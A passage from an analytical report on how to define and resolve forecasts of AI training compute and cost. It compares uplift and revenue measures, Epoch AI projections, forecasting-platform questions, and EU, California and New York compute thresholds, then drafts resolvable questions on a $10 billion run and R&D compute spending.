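
Other revisions in the same update were unrelated to training practice. The project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project had used METR's time horizons to set the ability required, but found this unsatisfactory because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to such a system. It added the leading developer's revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) as alternative measures.

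In the simple version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 delays it until spring 2030. Uplift is more closely related than run cost to what these forecasters care about, but it is no easier to observe.

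Revenue is easier to check. According to the paper, it has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

The update also added an explicit simulation of the leading developer's training run, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method. This delay makes very fast progress less likely. The simulation also makes it possible to estimate what would happen if a government restricted the compute available for AI development. A training run can therefore be worth modelling even when its cost is a poor forecasting target.

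### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI kept the largest training run as the starting point for its projections and lowered its median for 2030 because of electricity supply, not changes in training. To check its assumptions, it asked 13 staff members in March 2025 to forecast investment in the largest run of 2028. Their average roughly matched the median scenario.

Its decision to count DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model does respond to newer practice. The researchers wanted to avoid counting large numbers of post-trained variants that are hard to track, though they accept that some could be important in their own right.

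Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars, a thousand times the compute of today's largest models, and gigawatts of electrical power. Giving all three measures makes the forecast easier to check, since a data centre's power supply is much more visible than the computing inside it. But the measures could diverge, because training runs and sites no longer match one to one.

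Another option is to define the target relative to the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed thresholds of training compute by 2028, and also considers relative thresholds. Relative thresholds do not become obsolete as runs grow. But to apply one, a regulator has to know the size of the largest run, the figure developers are least likely to publish.

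### Questions on forecasting platforms

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people how much developers would spend on compute in the "largest AI experiment" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the median answers for 2024 as $35 million from people with strong forecasting records and $60 million from subject experts.

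Either group could claim to have been close. The most expensive model published by the end of 2024 was Llama 3.1-405B, at about $50 million. GPT-4.5 was not released until February 2025, but most of its $390 million training run may well have taken place before the deadline. The right answer is about eight times higher if the date refers to training rather than publication.

Some participants also doubted that the question would stay meaningful. One wrote that by 2050 it might not be "coherent to talk about a single AI experiment", because people would improve long-lived models bit by bit. Another suggested that developers might move to modular systems, so that total spending would rise while each experiment stayed small. The participants raised these concerns about the distant future, but they became practical within about three years.

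The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about infrastructure on a much larger scale. In a late 2025 survey, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it asked for the world's total capacity of hyperscale data centres, meaning sites of at least 100 megawatts. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This question has a clear unit and an outside authority, the International Energy Agency. But it covers all kinds of cloud computing, and the institute did not present it as a replacement for the question on experiments.

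Metaculus, a forecasting website, has also changed its wording. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) uses an older unit, the petaFLOPS-day, equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A companion question asks for the "highest estimated computation" in FLOP. The word "estimated" lets people settle the question with the highest published estimate, since nobody can look up the true maximum. Metaculus also has a question on the most expensive run in dollars, so it has added units without dropping the old one.

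Relying on an official body to decide whether a milestone has been met is also risky. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump had that day revoked the executive order requiring developers to report such models. The revocation was unrelated to how much compute anyone was using.

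RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has the most complete rules. It asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, before June 2027. The answer depends on the developer's own statement or, if there is none, on Epoch AI's estimate, however low Epoch's confidence in it. If Epoch stops publishing estimates, the initiative will consult experts. The model must be published before the deadline, which avoids the ambiguity over GPT-4.5. The question becomes void if new evidence shows that a model published before the question opened had already passed the threshold.

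The rules still do not define which phases of training count, so one developer could report pretraining alone while another included RL and synthetic data, and both statements would be decisive. They cover the case where Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, but not the case where it publishes estimates for other models and omits the one that would decide the outcome.

Forecasting questions with dollar thresholds are also sensitive to chip prices. Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced* concerns a run with a total compute cost above $1 billion before the end of 2026. It can be resolved using Epoch AI's calculation from a disclosed FLOP count and the market price of chip-hours. That rule is hard to apply because so few developers disclose FLOP. It also needs a date for the price, since a rise in chip rents can push the calculated cost of a run the size of Grok 4's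 above $1 billion.

Traders had raised other difficulties earlier, in the comments on Manifold's *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?* One asked what would happen if a company spent $1 billion on a failed attempt at a model, fixed the errors and started again, which could count as two runs or as one run at double the price. The same discussion included the point that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, but the public learned of it only in 2023.

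### What lawmakers count

Lawmakers have an advantage over forecasters because they can require a developer to do the calculation and report the result, but they still have to define what the calculation includes.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption brings extra duties, though a developer can contest it. An explanatory passage in the Act counts compute from all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This description clearly covers RL too. The legal total is therefore broader than Denain and Wu's definition of the final training run, which counts synthetic data generation as R&D instead.

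For distillation, this wording covers the computing used to run the teacher in order to train the student. In the earlier example of a teacher ten times the size of its student, counting that computing raises the student's total more than fourfold. But the passage does not mention the computing used to train the teacher itself.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and count later development by the same company as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Developers may estimate compute from either their hardware or the model's size and data, provided they expect the result to be accurate to within 30%. A company with complete logs should be able to meet that standard, but an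 outsider whose estimate could be off by a factor of three would not.

California first defined its threshold partly in dollars. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

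SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the cost test. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of RL would therefore be covered. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including revenue from affiliates.

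New York's legislature took distillation more seriously. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. In the earlier example of a $900 million teacher with three students costing $50 million each, this rule would cover all three students without counting any of the teacher's cost toward theirs. The bill defined compute cost as the cost of compute for the final training run, at average US cloud prices when training began. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on such runs.

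New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's AI law. The amended act defines a large developer by annual revenue of $500 million, whereas the earlier version used $100 million spent on training compute.

These changes from cost to revenue seem to have come from political negotiation rather than from new training methods. California's explicit mention of RL is closer to a response to new methods. Dropping the cost test also keeps training runs from falling out of coverage as computing gets cheaper. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example cost $160 million. If chip-hour prices followed the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, the same run would cost less than $100 million within about 15 months, and a law requiring both conditions would stop covering it. Linking the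 threshold to consumer prices would make this happen sooner, because the threshold would rise while the cost of computing fell.

Accountants can easily calculate a company's revenue, but revenue describes the company rather than its models. A well-funded laboratory with no products could do the world's largest training run and still have revenue below $500 million.

### The targets compared

The table applies the four tests from the start of the report to the main targets.

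| Target | Is it well defined? | Can outsiders observe it? | What does it predict? | Is it comparable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | Only after fixing phases and prices | Rarely; estimates can be off threefold | Commitment to one model | Poorly, as chip prices change |
| One model's training FLOP | Mostly, but teachers and updates need rules | Partly, through estimates and reports | Which models a law will cover | Better than dollars, though methods improve |
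| A developer's capacity in H100-equivalents | Fairly well, except where companies share chips | Yes for some developers | What the developer could train or serve | Well |
| Data-centre gigawatts | Yes | Yes | Growth of computing in general | Moderately; newer chips do more per watt |
| Annual R&D compute spending | Yes, if developers use the same categories | Sometimes, through company filings | The pace of research | Poorly without a price adjustment |
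| ECI score | Yes, for a stated version | Yes, for released models | Performance on benchmarks | Only within one version |
| Coding uplift | Loosely | Mainly through surveys | Automation of AI research | Uncertain |
| Developer revenue | Yes | Yes for listed companies | Commercial size | Fairly well |

No target passes all four tests, but a forecaster who wants to keep the dollar milestone can fix most of its definition problems by writing a longer question.

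### Rewriting "a $10 billion training run by 2028"

Even the date in this forecast needs attention. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The trends described earlier put a $10 billion run in late 2027 or late 2028, so the choice could decide the outcome. A version that people could resolve would read:

> Before 1 January 2029, will any developer have spent at least $10 billion, in 2026 dollars, on the computing that trained one AI model, whether or not it released the model?

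The question would need these rules:

- Scope: count pretraining, fine-tuning and RL, including the model's attempts at tasks and the models that score them. Leave out experiments, staff, purchased tasks and synthetic data made outside the run.
- Updates: add up every stage of training whose parameters the model inherited, back to the start of pretraining. A restart from scratch begins a new total.
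- Shared models: count a base model in full toward each version made from it. Do not add a teacher's training to its student's total, but let the teacher qualify in its own right.
- Price: multiply the hours used on each type of chip by the average US price of a one-year rental in the month that stage of training began. For a chip that nobody rents out, use the price of the closest Nvidia chip, adjusted for speed. Convert to 2026 dollars with the US consumer price index.
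- Evidence: use the developer's published chip-hours if they cover all of these phases. Otherwise use Epoch AI's central estimate, adjusted to these rules, and failing that the median estimate of three experts named when the question opens.
- Silence: wait until the end of 2029. Resolve to No only if the evidence rules out a $10 billion run at every developer that could have afforded one. If the evidence supports neither answer, annul the question.

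Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on pretraining and $2.5 billion on RL, then makes two updates at $1 billion each. If the second update builds on the first, the model's total is $10.5 billion and the answer is Yes. If both updates start from the original release, each version totals $9.5 billion and the answer is No. Under the cumulative rule, a frequently updated model can still gradually pass the threshold, but the deadline limits how long its costs can accumulate.

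Fixing the price at the start of each stage prevents a later chip shortage from changing the answer. New York's original bill and SB 1047 took the same approach. Year-long rental contracts are a better basis for that price than short-term rates, which can include a large premium when chips are scarce.

A $10 billion threshold is high but physically plausible. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 billion buys 5 billion hours, enough to run 2.1 million chips for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so a $10 billion run on them would need more capacity than this.

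Leaving out synthetic data makes the total narrower than the European one. Including it would make the total more complete, but outsiders seldom know how much a developer generated, and one dataset may serve several models. A forecasting question that excludes synthetic data is therefore more likely to get an answer.

Annulling questions because of silence also biases the remaining ones toward Yes, since a Yes is easier to establish than a No. Forecasters should give two probabilities, one that the run happens and one that the question resolves at all. Treating silence as No would be simpler, but it would reward people for predicting secrecy.

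### A companion question on R&D compute

A second question can follow the spending that the run leaves out. If final runs took the same 9.6% of R&D compute spending as at OpenAI in 2024, $10 billion of them would correspond to about $104 billion. A suitable question is therefore:

> Will any AI developer spend at least $100 billion, in 2026 dollars, on R&D compute during calendar year 2028?

R&D compute would include experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, failed runs, final runs and the compute used by AI research agents. It would exclude inference for customers, staff pay and purchased data. Rented chips would count at the price the developer paid. Hardware the developer owned would count at the year's depreciation plus running costs, so that a company could not lower its figure by buying chips instead of renting them. Spending would count in the year the developer used the chips,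 even if its accounts spread the expense over several years.

Counting only R&D spending avoids one dispute that affects total spending. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and the two developers have accounted for that computing differently. According to Epoch AI, the choice of method may change estimates of their total compute by 10–25%. An R&D total would exclude this computing under either method because it serves customers.

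The question would also stay informative if developers moved resources away from large runs. In Dean's forecast, training falls from 40% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 20% in late 2027, while research experiments rise from 4% to 35%. A target based on large runs would leave out most of that growth.

The judges would look first to audited accounts or securities filings, then to a statement checked by an independent evaluator, and then to Epoch AI's central estimate. Many developers may publish only their total compute spending. A total below $100 billion would be enough for a No, because R&D spending could not exceed the total. If the total were higher, the judges would need an estimate of R&D's share. Epoch AI puts that share at roughly half for OpenAI in 2025, and at that rate a developer would have to spend about $200 billion in total to reach the threshold. If none of these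 sources resolved the question by the end of 2029, the judges would annul this question as well.
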